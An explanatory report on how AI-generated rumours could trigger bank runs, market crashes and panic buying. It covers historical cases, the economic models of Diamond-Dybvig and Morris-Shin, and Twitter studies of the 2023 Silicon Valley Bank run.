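# AI-generated rumours and fast panics: bank runs, market crashes and panic buying

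## How a rumour becomes a bank run, a market crash or a shortage

On a Monday morning in May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion at the Pentagon. Experts thought AI had probably generated the picture. US share indices dipped and soon recovered, and the Pentagon's protection agency and the local fire department said there had been no explosion, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon*.

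Rumours caused panics long before AI could generate pictures. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because each fears that the bank will be unable to pay those who wait. A flash crash is a steep fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. In panic buying, people buy things before they need them because they expect others to empty the shelves or pumps. Any of these can be a self-fulfilling panic, in which the rush causes the failure or shortage people feared, even if the fear had no basis at the start.

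The newer element is synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 countries, warned that generative AI could let malicious actors spread disinformation that sets off flash crashes and bank runs, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). Whether this could happen depends a good deal on how banks, markets and filling stations normally work.

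### Why banks, markets and pumps are exposed

A bank takes in money that depositors can withdraw at any moment and lends most of it to people who will repay over years. Economists call this maturity transformation. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), an account of work by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, explains that savers want their money within reach, while someone who has borrowed to buy a house needs to know that the lender will not suddenly demand repayment. A bank can satisfy both because its depositors do not all need their money on the same day.

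A hypothetical bank has $100 of deposits and $8 of its owners' money. It keeps $12 in cash and has lent out the other $96. A rumour then leads depositors to withdraw $30. The cash covers $12, so the bank has to sell loans quickly to raise the remaining $18. If buyers will pay only 70 cents on the dollar, it must sell nearly $26 of loans, and the loss of almost $8 uses up nearly all of the owners' money. One more dollar of withdrawals would leave the bank owing more than it has, even though it was sound that morning and every borrower is still paying on time. A depositor who foresaw this would have been right to withdraw early, even knowing that the rumour was false.

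Deposit insurance removes the reason to hurry, because the state guarantees deposits up to a limit and a depositor below it gets paid even if the bank fails. In the United States the limit is $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of ownership (Neely 2026, *Banking Analytics*). It was unchanged in September 2026, when a consortium of community banks was planning to offer private cover above it (Wack 2026, *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*). Britain raised its limit from £85,000 to £120,000 on 1 December 2025 (Bank of England 2025, *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000*).

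Most households' deposits fall under these limits, but many businesses' do not, since a firm's payroll alone can exceed $250,000. Neely puts uninsured deposits, the money above the limit, at 43.3% of all deposits in US commercial banks at the end of 2025. How much of that money depositors recover when a bank fails varies. Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work?* (2023) gives two cases from 2008: uninsured depositors at Washington Mutual got everything back because another bank bought it, while those at IndyMac recovered half. Because recovery is uncertain and a transfer costs next to nothing, a company treasurer does not need to be very sure of a rumour to act on it.

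The run on Signature Bank in New York in 2023 consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). A false story that reached a thousand finance departments with large deposits at a bank might therefore do it more harm than one that frightened a million people with small balances.

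A rumour can make share prices fall even if very few people believe it, because uncertainty alone can lead dealers to withdraw their offers to buy. On a stock exchange, buyers post the prices they will pay, sellers post the prices they will accept, and computers match them. The share price is the price of the latest match. Suppose buyers have posted orders for 1,000 shares at $100 and 2,000 more at $99.90. Someone who sells 3,000 shares at once uses up both orders, and the price ends ten cents lower. Now suppose an alarming headline appears, and most of the professional dealers who post these orders cancel them until they know more. That leaves orders for 500 shares at $100, 500 at $99.50 and 2,000 at $97, so the same sale lowers the price by 3%. Such falls tend to reverse if the report turns out to be false, because the companies are worth what they were before and buyers have good reason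 to return.

Shops and filling stations are exposed to panic buying because storage costs money, so they typically keep only enough stock for a few days' normal sales. The UK government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* describes a prevailing "Just in Time" model in which many food businesses keep low stocks and rely on frequent deliveries. Households do not hold much more. In a 2025 government survey cited in the National Audit Office's *Government must engage more with households, communities and industry*, 66% of respondents said they had about three days' worth of non-perishable food that needed no cooking.

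A country can therefore have plenty of petrol while its petrol stations run out. New Zealand requires importers to hold at least 28 days' worth, according to *Fuel security*, a page from the country's business ministry, MBIE. In March 2026 the country had 52 days' worth of fuel in total, but some stations still ran out. Their supplier, Gull, told the government that it had no problem with incoming supply and that demand was the cause, interest.co.nz reported. The bottleneck was delivery by lorry. Companies schedule tankers for normal demand, as Ball (2026) explains in a report for the broadcaster 1News, and rescheduling them takes time because drivers' hours are limited and each fuel brand runs its own deliveries.

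Drivers can cause long queues at petrol stations just by filling up early, as some rough arithmetic with invented figures shows. If drivers fill an empty tank once a fortnight, one in fourteen visits a pump on a given day. If half of them then decide to top up within the next two days, a quarter of all drivers arrive each day, three and a half times the usual number. Most still have some petrol, so the average purchase is half a tank and the volume sold rises by only about three quarters. The queue grows much faster than sales, and passing motorists can see it. Drivers who see a station with no petrol hurry to find another, which Terry Collins of the New Zealand motoring association AA called a "toilet paper issue", referring to the shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic.

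Real surges can be milder than that and still lower fuel stocks. After the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, average petrol sales at British filling stations rose by about 7% over four weeks and deliveries by about 4%, according to The Independent's *Fall in petrol and diesel stocks at UK filling stations* (2026). That gap was enough to make stocks fall.

### From rumour to action

A rumour does damage only if someone makes it, enough of the right people see it, they believe it or expect that others will, they act, and nobody corrects it in time. AI's effect on each of these steps therefore matters.

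AI has changed the making of the rumour more than any other step, by making fakes cheaper, faster to produce and more realistic. Say No to Disinfo, the group behind the study that Cyprus Mail covered, wrote that AI makes disinformation campaigns "easier, cheaper, quicker and more effective than ever before". The saving is mostly on pictures, voices and video, because a typed sentence was always free. Text alone is sometimes enough to move markets. *FinVet* (2025), a paper on detecting financial misinformation, recounts how a false report of an explosion at the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in 2013, wiped $130 billion off US shares.

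AI can easily produce many versions of a story, but getting people to see them is harder to automate. That still depends on who follows an account, how the platform ranks its posts and whether the account looks official. Many accounts that shared the Pentagon picture had a blue check mark, which Twitter was by then giving to any paying subscriber.

Realistic images and video should make a rumour more believable, because a picture looks like evidence in a way that a bare claim does not. But people can join a bank run without believing the rumour behind it. A depositor may recognise a video as fake and still think that other depositors will believe it, so it is safer to withdraw before they do. This reasoning doesn't depend on AI, and applies equally to a story whispered in a queue, as long as people know that others have heard it.

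AI has so far done little to change how people act on a rumour. Online banking already let customers move money in seconds before generative AI arrived, and drivers still have to go to the pump to buy fuel. The possible exception is the AI agent, software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as trading or moving deposits. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that such agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The experts Crosman consulted for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) thought this would not happen soon, because of technical hurdles and because most depositors leave their money where it is. The two views are compatible, since Barr was describing what agents could do once people give them control of their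 accounts, and the doubt is about how many people will.

Correction is slow, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone in authority has to hear the rumour, find out the facts and reach the same people the rumour reached. AI can add to this work by producing new fakes while officials are still denying the last one. The larger difficulty is that some claims are much harder to refute than others. Anyone near the Pentagon could see that it was not on fire, but depositors cannot see for themselves whether a bank is solvent, and they would expect the bank to deny the rumour whether or not it was true.

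AI does not raise the share of a bank's deposits above the insured limit or lower the amount of petrol in the tanks. These quantities determine how widely a rumour has to spread before it does harm.

### How fast each panic moves

In markets the whole sequence can take minutes, and its early stages milliseconds, because trading programs scan headlines and sell before a person has finished reading. Banks lose deposits over hours or days. With fuel and groceries, the sequence takes days, sometimes longer. Diesel sales in South Africa, for example, stayed above February's level for twelve days in a row in March 2026 after a price shock, according to Focus on Transport's *From price shock to panic buying* (2026).

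| Episode | What happened | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report of a White House explosion, 2013 | US shares lost $130 billion in value | Minutes | *FinVet* |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 25% of deposits left; customers had ordered out another 62% for the next day | 1 day | St. Louis Fed |
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | The bank lost 30% of its funding | 10 days | St. Louis Fed |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10.1% of deposits left | 16 days | St. Louis Fed |
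| British filling stations, 2026 | Average petrol stocks fell from 44–47% to 36% | 4 days from the start of the war | The Independent |
| South African diesel, 2026 | Sales climbed to more than 12% above the baseline | 12 days | Focus on Transport |

The St. Louis Fed essay argues that the banks of 2023 differed from earlier ones less because of smartphones than because their depositors knew each other or were in the same line of business, and so moved together. Large companies could already move money electronically in the late 1970s, and an official of the time described the run on Continental Illinois as a "lightning fast" removal of deposits by wire. The essay estimates that later technology saved smaller depositors some hours, or a day or two. If the essay is right, spreading rumours faster adds less to the danger than the figures for 2023 suggest, and a rumour would probably work more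 slowly among scattered depositors than inside a close-knit industry.

A panic's speed is a poor guide to how long its damage lasts. Share prices fall fastest and also recover fastest, although anyone who sold at the bottom has lost the money for good. Exchanges can also gain time with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or limits trading when a price moves by more than a set amount. A bank run leaves more hours for a denial, but a bank that has closed does not usually reopen and carry on as before. Panic buying of fuel leaves days to respond, but even a correct announcement that the country has plenty of fuel does not refill empty filling stations, which need deliveries by lorry.

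### True rumours, false rumours and AI-made ones

People often blame "misinformation" for panics set off by largely accurate information. Silicon Valley Bank, the usual example of a social-media bank run, had real weaknesses. *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) mentions its poor risk management. A true rumour may spread through the same channels as a false one, but a fact-check won't stop it.

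The second group is false rumours made without AI, and the evidence on them has by far the longest record. It includes the hacked tweet of 2013 and recycled footage, which is genuine old or unrelated material passed off as showing a current event. The third group, which is small so far, is false rumours made with AI, like the Pentagon picture. Mixing up the groups misstates what happened and leads to bad remedies. Software that spots AI-generated images will pass recycled footage because the footage is real. A provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was edited, can expose an old or doctored clip but is no help against a typed sentence.

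The best long record of the harm false rumours can do to banks comes from *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), which used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Among the runs on national banks (those with a federal charter), the paper identifies 53 that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion unconnected with the state of the bank or the economy. Of those 53 runs, 11% ended in failure, well below the rate for runs in general, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

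That is reassuring about sound banks, but 53 is a small number, and 11% of it is about six banks. The survivors often had time to bring in cash, or to suspend withdrawals while examiners went through the books, but a modern bank that loses a quarter of its deposits in a day has less time. The finding also makes the distinction between true and false rumours less clear, because an invented story can hit a bank that happens to be unsound, and the bank then fails much as it would have if the story had been true.

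There is no comparable record for rumours made with AI. In February 2025 the OECD's monitor of harm from AI classed AI-driven bank runs as a hazard, not an incident, because none had occurred (*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, 2025). Harm to markets may be further along. Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) argue in *Narrative Integrity Risk* that coordinated market manipulation with AI is "already well underway" and doing real damage.

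## Theory: when a false signal can start a run

Most of the banks that Correia, Luck and Verner identified as facing a false rumour survived it. In economists' models of bank runs, such a rumour can make a sound bank fail, but only if it meets certain conditions.

### Two outcomes for the same bank

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). Depositors put their money in a bank without knowing when they will need it back. Some will need it soon, and the rest can wait. The bank invests in long projects that pay well if completed but return only the original investment if stopped early. It promises people who withdraw early slightly more than they put in, which insures them against needing cash soon. The bank pays early withdrawals in order of arrival until the money runs out, and those who waited share whatever is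 left.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example in which 100 people deposit $1 each and 25 of them need their money early. The bank pays $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and its projects double in value if it leaves them alone. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank has to cash in $32 of its projects. The other $68 grows to $136, so the 75 people who waited get $1.81 each, more than they would have got by withdrawing early. But if everyone tries to withdraw early, the bank owes $128 and can raise only $100. The first 78 people in the queue get their money and anyone who waited gets nothing, so withdrawing early is the better choice when everyone else is doing it.

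Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by acting differently if everyone else carried on as they were. The bank and its projects are the same in both, and only the depositors' expectations of one another differ. Diamond and Dybvig argue that almost anything could change those expectations, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or "even sunspots". Economists now use "sunspot" for any irrelevant event that people react to anyway, which would include an invented news story.

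A false story would have to reach many depositors to start a run, though. In Diamond's example, a depositor who can wait should wait unless more than 56% of depositors are going to withdraw, and normally 25% do. A lie that reached a tenth of the patient depositors would not start a run even if they all withdrew. Diamond writes that a run can start from nothing only if nearly all depositors see something and believe that others see it too. A newspaper report could start one even if many readers knew it was inaccurate. The effects are less certain when people see a rumour only imperfectly. In a model by Chao Gu (2010), each depositor gets a slightly different version of a meaningless signal, and the result can be a full run, a partial run or no run.

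Deposit insurance removes the bad outcome from the 1983 model, and if everyone believes the guarantee, the state never has to honour it. But *Information Acquisition in Rumor Based Bank Runs* (He and Manela, 2012) reports that more than half of the depositors who ran on Washington Mutual in 2008 were insured. They may have feared a temporary freeze on their accounts or doubted that the insurance fund was large enough, and one depositor did not want the bother.

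### How many withdrawals a bank can stand

A still simpler example shows what determines the tipping point. Depositors put 100 into a bank, which lends out all of it. The loans pay 1.2 for every 1 lent if the bank holds them to the end, but only 0.8 if it sells them early. Anyone who withdraws early gets back what they put in, and those who wait share the rest.

Suppose depositors withdraw 30. Each loan sold brings in 0.8, so the bank has to sell 37.5 of its loans. The remaining 62.5 eventually pay 75, which gives the depositors who waited about 1.07 for each of the 70 they left in, more than the 1 received by those who withdrew. If depositors withdraw 40 instead, the bank sells 50 of its loans, the other 50 pay 60, and those who waited get exactly 1. If withdrawals exceed 40, those who waited would have done better to withdraw, and once withdrawals reach 80 the bank has no loans left to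 sell.

In general, if the loans pay R when held and L when sold early, and a share f of the deposits leaves, each 1 left in the bank pays R(1 − f/L)/(1 − f). That is more than 1 when f is below L(R − 1)/(R − L). With R at 1.2 and L at 0.8, the threshold is 40%. If the loans are easier to sell and L is 0.95, the threshold rises to 76%.

| Share of deposits withdrawn early | Payment per 1 left in, if early sale fetches 0.8 | Payment per 1 left in, if early sale fetches 0.95 |
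|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 76% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.63 |

To bring down the first bank, a false rumour would have to make depositors expect 40% of the money to be withdrawn. The figure for the second bank is 76%, although both banks' loans are equally good. If the loans could be sold early for the full 1, waiting would always pay 1.2, and no rumour could make it sensible to withdraw early.

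The threshold also depends on the quality of the loans. If they will pay only 1.05 when held, and still fetch 0.8 in a quick sale, the threshold falls from 40% to 16%. If they will pay less than 1 even when held, depositors are better off withdrawing whatever the others do, and a rumour that the bank is in trouble is true.

Insurance limits how much money is likely to move. If 70% of deposits are insured and stay put, at most 30% can leave, which is too little to make waiting a mistake at either bank. Neely put uninsured deposits at 43.3% across US commercial banks as a whole. If all that money left, it would just cross the first threshold and fall well short of the second. A lie is therefore most dangerous to a sound bank that owes much of its money to uninsured depositors and could not quickly sell its assets for close to their full value.

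L can also change during the run. Buyers who have heard the rumour may offer less for the loans because they half believe it or know that the bank has to sell. A central bank raises L if it lends against the loans at close to their full value.

### Why a public story carries extra weight

The 1983 model allows two outcomes but gives no way to tell which will happen, or how often. Later economists addressed this with global games, models in which each person has slightly different information about the facts and must guess what others will do.

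*Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) uses a simplified model of a bank run. A patient depositor who withdraws gets 0, and one who stays gets the bank's return minus the share of other patient depositors who withdraw. For example, if the return is 0.6 and 30% of the others withdraw, staying is worth 0.3. If everyone knows the return exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are again two equilibria.

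Now suppose that each depositor has only an estimate of the return, with a small error that differs from person to person. A depositor whose estimate leaves her undecided has no reason to think she is more pessimistic or optimistic than the others, so she expects half of them to have lower estimates and withdraw. Staying is then worth the return minus one half, so she can be undecided only if she estimates the return at one half. Depositors with lower estimates withdraw, and those with higher estimates stay. There is now only one possible outcome instead of two, and it depends on the state of the bank.

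The small errors matter because they link each depositor's choice to the choices of people with slightly different estimates. Someone who thinks the return is below 0 will leave whatever the others do. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 knows that many others probably have estimates below 0, so she leaves too, which gives the person with the next-highest estimate a reason to leave. A similar chain starts with depositors confident enough to stay whatever the others do, and works downwards until the two chains meet. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, proved that this argument holds in a model much closer to Diamond and Dybvig's, however rare the extreme cases are.

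In their version, the undecided depositor treats every level of withdrawals as equally likely, from only those who need the money up to everybody. The same reasoning can be applied to the small bank above if nobody there needs money early and depositors care only about their average payment. When early sale fetches 0.8, waiting is worth 0.72 on average and withdrawing 0.98, so depositors run. At 0.95, waiting is worth 1.01 and withdrawing just under 1, so they stay. Real banks are less prone to runs than this, because many of their depositors have insurance and many never think of moving their money. Still, the calculation shows that the price of a hurried sale can decide whether depositors run. *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, a more recent model of this type, has depositors estimate that price directly and run if their estimate is too low. A false story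 about what a bank's loans would fetch could then cause a run without alleging that the bank had lost any money.

A signal unrelated to the bank is less able to start a run in global games than in the 1983 model. Goldstein and Pauzner find no equilibrium in which depositors ignore what they know about the bank and follow such a signal, called a sunspot. A lie can therefore start a run only if it changes what people believe about the bank, or what they think others believe about it.

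Public news is well suited to changing what depositors expect each other to do. In Morris and Shin's model of a bank run, suppose the news puts the return at 0.7. At one illustrative setting for the accuracy of the news and of private information, depositors stay if their own estimate of the return, after taking the news into account, is above 0.37. If the news puts the return at 0.3, they stay only if their estimate is above 0.63. A depositor whose final estimate is 0.5 therefore stays in the first case and leaves in the second. She thinks equally well of the bank in both cases, but after bad news she expects the other depositors to be more pessimistic than she is.

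For Morris and Shin's result to guarantee a single outcome, depositors must also have good enough information of their own. Most people probably know little about their bank's loans beyond what everyone can read, and in that case a run can again depend on expectations alone.

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) uses a different model, with no bank, to calculate the extra weight people give to a public signal. People try to choose an action that is close to the truth and also close to what others choose. Each person has a private signal and sees a public one. If the two are equally accurate, someone who cared only about the truth would give each a weight of one half. Someone who cares equally about the truth and about matching the others gives the public signal two thirds, because it is also the better guide to what the others will do. An error of 9 in the public signal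 then moves everyone's action by 6 instead of 4.5, even though nobody in the model is gullible or irrational.

People give the same weight to accurate public statements, including a central bank's denial of a rumour. In *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Morris and Shin, Svensson (2005) shows that more public information does good in their model except in very special circumstances. If the public and private signals are equally accurate, people are better off with the public one than without it. However, his calculation concerns noisy but honest signals. A successful forgery does harm because people give it the weight they would give an honest report.

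### What checking a rumour does

Real rumours reach people at different times, and some people look into them before acting. He and Manela's model includes both features, unlike the models so far, in which everyone decides at the same moment. In their model, word spreads of an event that may have left a solvent bank short of cash. Depositors who hear the rumour can spend time or money finding out more, and what they find may be good, bad or inconclusive. The event is real, so the model fits a fabricated story only as long as depositors suspect that it contains some truth.

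Depositors who find bad news withdraw at once. Those with inconclusive results would like to stay, since their deposits earn interest, but they know that others may have found something worse and may already be withdrawing. They wait a while and then withdraw too. If the bank survives past the point when a weak bank would have failed, they conclude that it has enough cash and bring their money back.

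Checking can cause a run that would not have happened without it. If nobody can check and everyone decides to wait an hour longer, the bank lasts an hour longer, which makes it safe to wait another hour, and so on without end. Once people can check, those who find bad news keep withdrawing while the others wait, so waiting the extra hour becomes risky. Research by He and Manela finds that making checking easier makes a run more likely. This complicates the common advice to verify before acting, and the same problem would arise with a chatbot that could summarise a bank's accounts in seconds.

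Finding out that a video is fake removes one reason to withdraw, but a depositor who investigates the bank may also learn that it really is short of cash. He and Manela recommend that regulators publish reliable information about which banks are solvent, through stress tests for example, so that fewer depositors investigate for themselves. They also acknowledge that if a run is coming anyway, such checking may spare the stronger banks.

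In the model, a faster-spreading rumour makes a run more likely and leaves the bank less time. Suppose a bank can pay out 40% of its deposits, everyone who hears the rumour withdraws at once, and each hour the rumour reaches 10% of the depositors who have not yet heard it. The bank runs out of money in about five hours. If the rumour reaches 20% of them an hour, the bank runs out in about half that time.

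The model cannot be used to test the effect of faster transfers because its withdrawals are already instant, but the example can include a delay. If each payment takes a day to leave the bank, the bank has a day and five hours instead of five hours. The depositors' reasons for leaving are the same in both cases. With instant payments, the bank loses a day in which to borrow, or to find buyers who will pay 0.95 for its loans instead of 0.8. In the small bank, that drop in price lowered the threshold from 76% to 40%. However, depositors who can leave in seconds have less need to leave early as a precaution, which helps the bank only if they think they will spot the trouble in time.

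Washington Mutual's last months fit the pattern of waiting and returning. As He and Manela recount, depositors withdrew $9 billion over 20 days in July 2008, while rumours circulated online but nobody publicly reported a run. The bank survived, and much of the money came back. In September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, depositors withdrew $15 billion in 15 days, and regulators closed Washington Mutual.

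### Why knowing the truth helps a trader more than a depositor

A trader who knows that an alarming headline is false can buy shares at $97 and sell them for $100 when the truth comes out. The more people believe the headline, the further the price falls and the more the trader can make. The trader's buying also helps push the price back up.

A depositor at the small bank who knows that a rumour is false has no such opportunity. By staying, the depositor earns at most 20 cents on each dollar and could lose the whole dollar, and the reason to withdraw gets stronger as more people believe the rumour. If the depositor withdraws, the bank has to sell more loans, which helps to make the rumour come true. Drivers who know there is no fuel shortage but expect a queue by the evening are in much the same position.

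The contrast is weaker over very short periods. A trader who buys after a false headline needs spare money and must be able to hold the shares until the price recovers. Someone who expects others to keep selling for another minute may prefer to sell first and buy back later. The economists He and Manela adapted their bank model from work by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier on price bubbles, in which traders notice a mispricing at different times and may delay betting against it. So a false headline can move prices even when many traders doubt it.

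A fall in a bank's share price can also frighten its depositors. He and Manela leave share prices out of their model, but they note that such a public signal could help depositors to coordinate. A false report might then lower the share price first and so prompt withdrawals, with the price recovering after the deposits have gone.

### Panic or bad loans?

Some economists, including Gary Gorton, Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason, doubt that panic explains much. They point out that runs tend to follow bad news about the economy or the banks, and conclude that depositors are mostly reacting to real losses. Gorton made an influential case for this view in 1988. If they are right, a false rumour can at most change when a failing bank closes.

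The theory itself also suggests that outside investors should end such a run. Loans that sell for 0.8 and will pay 1.2 are a bargain, so investors should bring in money to buy them, which would raise the price. Christiano, Dalgic and Li (2022), in *Modeling the Great Recession as a Bank Panic*, found that accounts of the 2008 crisis as a pure panic depend on ruling out this new money. Across a range of models, the entry costs needed to keep it out look implausibly large. Their criticism concerns a run on the banking sector over a whole recession, but a single bank that loses its deposits in a day may not have time to find those investors.

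The reply to Gorton's side comes from global games. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, the state of the economy determines whether a run happens, but most runs are still panics, meaning that depositors would have stayed if they had expected others to stay. Bad news makes each depositor more pessimistic about whether the others will stay. Runs would therefore happen when fundamentals (the real condition of banks and the economy) are bad, whether depositors were reacting to losses or to each other, so the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

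That answer seems right, but it makes the panic view harder to refute, because the same historical pattern now fits both views. It also limits the panic view, because in these models a bank in good enough condition does not suffer a run. Lies therefore matter only when they are about banks between the clearly strong and the clearly doomed. We need evidence to know how many banks are in that range. The 11% failure rate after the false rumours of 1863 to 1934 suggests that the range was fairly narrow then, though banks had more time to find cash than they do now.

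### Predictions that evidence can test

Morris and Shin offer the most useful prediction for separating the two sides. Public signals should affect depositors' behaviour more than the facts justify, even after researchers account for the bank's true condition. Two banks with similar losses and uninsured deposits should then fare differently if one attracts much more public attention. If fundamentals explain everything, the extra attention should make little difference. The US bank runs of March 2023 offer a way to test this, but a clean test is difficult because people also post more about banks that are weak in ways researchers cannot measure.

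Diamond's argument requires that at least some people who know a story is false would withdraw anyway because they expect others to believe it. Surveys and experiments can test this. Exposing a fake should stop most runs on sound banks if people who recognise it nearly always leave their money where it is. But if they withdraw regardless, a fact-check will help much less than a deposit guarantee.

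Case histories provide evidence about the size of the tipping point. The same kind of rumour should do more harm to banks with many uninsured deposits and hard-to-sell assets. Rumours that everyone can see should also do more harm than ones passed privately between a few people.

The models also differ over what happens afterwards. He and Manela expect better-informed depositors to leave first and, if the bank survives, some people to return money while others are still withdrawing it. Washington Mutual did regain deposits after its first run. At an Indian bank studied by Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri, most depositors who ran never restored their old balances, which He and Manela suggest could happen when customers can move to a competing bank. Share prices should recover more fully than deposits once a report turns out to be false.

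## Statistical studies of Twitter and the March 2023 bank runs

The American bank runs of March 2023 are the best test so far of whether public attention makes a run worse than a bank's condition alone would. Researchers have millions of Twitter posts from the period, minute-by-minute share prices and, in one study, confidential records of the payments that left each bank.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

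Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. It had put much of their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, estimated that higher rates had cut the market value of SVB's assets by about 12%, close to the median for the banks they studied. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, however, cite a ranking that places SVB's losses among the worst tenth.

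SVB's deposits were much more unusual. About 94% of the money was above the insurance limit, which put SVB in the most exposed 1% of American banks. That share was larger than the 76% withdrawal that would have made the sturdier of the two banks in the earlier worked example fail.

An investor had described most of these weaknesses in a Twitter thread on 18 January, but few people shared it. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Posts mentioning its stock-market ticker, SIVB, rose sharply at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday. Posts using the bank's ordinary name jumped about two and a half hours later, according to Cookson and Schiller. Investors tend to write the ticker, while a worried customer would write "SVB", so the order suggests that investors reacted first. Posts by people whose profiles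 called them founders or entrepreneurs also surged after the first wave, and this time users retweeted the January thread more than 1,000 times.

Jones (2024) reported for Reuters that depositors withdrew $42 billion in ten hours. By the end of Thursday, customers had requested roughly another $100 billion in withdrawals for the next day. Most of that money never left because regulators closed the bank. News of the closure broke shortly before noon on Friday.

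Between 8 and 13 March, users posted 6,528 tweets about SVB containing words such as "withdraw". That was about five times the number for First Republic, the next most discussed bank, which failed on 1 May. Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) blames influential members of the start-up community for spreading panic on Twitter.

Tweets may have contributed to the run on SVB, but the bank's customers also knew each other through their investors and could phone or message one another. Researchers can count only the tweets. The Financial Stability Board (2024) found "some evidence" that social media influenced some of the 2023 runs, but added that the depositors at the centre of them probably had other sources of information. We can't tell from the SVB timeline alone how the run would have gone without Twitter.

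### Comparing banks that had more and less attention

Cookson and his co-authors therefore studied all listed American banks. They collected 5,399,740 original tweets that tagged a bank's ticker between January 2020 and 13 March 2023. To measure each bank's exposure to Twitter, they counted the posts about it from 1 January to 15 February 2023, before talk of bank runs had spread, and sorted the banks into thirds by that count. The median bank in the top third had 344 posts per 30 days, compared with 22.5 in the bottom third.

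The early dates matter because posts from January could not have been reactions to a fall in share prices in March. The old posts also do not seem to have contained many warnings. Of those retweeted at least once, fewer than 5% were retweeted during the run. The count mostly measures how large an audience a bank already had when the trouble started.

Daily withdrawals from individual banks are confidential, so the study uses falls in share prices to approximate the severity of a run. In the current version, revised in August 2025, banks that had been heavily discussed on Twitter beforehand lost 4.3 percentage points more of their market value during the SVB run. For example, if a little-discussed bank's shares fell by 15%, those of a similar but much-discussed bank would fall by 19.3%.

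Twitter attention did more damage at banks that were already vulnerable. The 2023 drafts measure vulnerability by multiplying a bank's losses on its assets by its share of uninsured deposits. The reasoning is that losses worry depositors, but only uninsured depositors have much reason to act. Cookson and colleagues reported in June 2023 that, among the most vulnerable banks, those with a lot of Twitter activity lost about 30% of their market value between 6 and 14 March, while those with little lost about 15%.

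The same combination of prior Twitter exposure and vulnerability also predicted larger deposit outflows in the first quarter of 2023, which gives some support for using share prices as a proxy for withdrawals. But the deposit figures are quarterly, so they cannot show whether the money left in the hours after a burst of tweets.

In the study's hourly share-price data, heavy posting about a bank over the previous four hours predicted a fall in its shares once the run had begun, particularly if the bank was vulnerable. Posts made before a fall cannot be comments on it. They could have been responses to earlier falls, but the June 2023 draft accounted for those. The result makes it less likely that the posts were merely a response to a bank's troubles, but does not rule it out. A news report could have caused both the posts and the fall, with people tweeting about it at once and investors selling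 over the next few hours.

### Attention and tone

The study changed considerably between its first draft and the current version.

| Version | Extra loss of market value at banks with high Twitter exposure | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About 6 points | More negative posts went with larger price falls within minutes |
| June 2023 | 6.6 points | As in April |
| August 2025 | 4.3 points | Negative tone did not amplify run risk |

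In the drafts, Cookson and colleagues compared the last share price recorded between 15 and 5 minutes before a tweet with the first one recorded between 5 and 15 minutes after it. Prices fell further around more negative tweets. In the June draft, this effect was roughly ten times as strong when the tweet's author belonged to the start-up community or the tweet used words associated with contagion. The press covered the research, and Fortune (2023) described it as a comparison of share prices with the number of negative tweets.

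By August 2025 the emphasis had moved to Twitter attention, meaning how much people post about a bank, whether or not the posts are negative. Cookson and colleagues now find that attention amplified the risk of a run, particularly when users retweeted posts widely, and that negative sentiment did not. The earlier and later findings could both be true, since a gloomy post might lower a share price for ten minutes without worsening a run on a weak bank. But the later finding contradicts the idea, drawn from the 2023 coverage, that angry tweets are the thing to watch.

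A bank that watches only the tone of posts about it could miss the danger of a run. Suppose it normally gets 100 posts a day, 30 of them negative, and one morning it gets 5,000, of which 1,000 are negative and the rest are questions, jokes, links to news stories and people telling each other to stay calm. The negative share has fallen from 30% to 20%, so a gauge of average tone shows an improvement. But depositors can now see from fifty times as many posts that other people are thinking about the bank, and in the models of Morris and Shin, that awareness is the danger.

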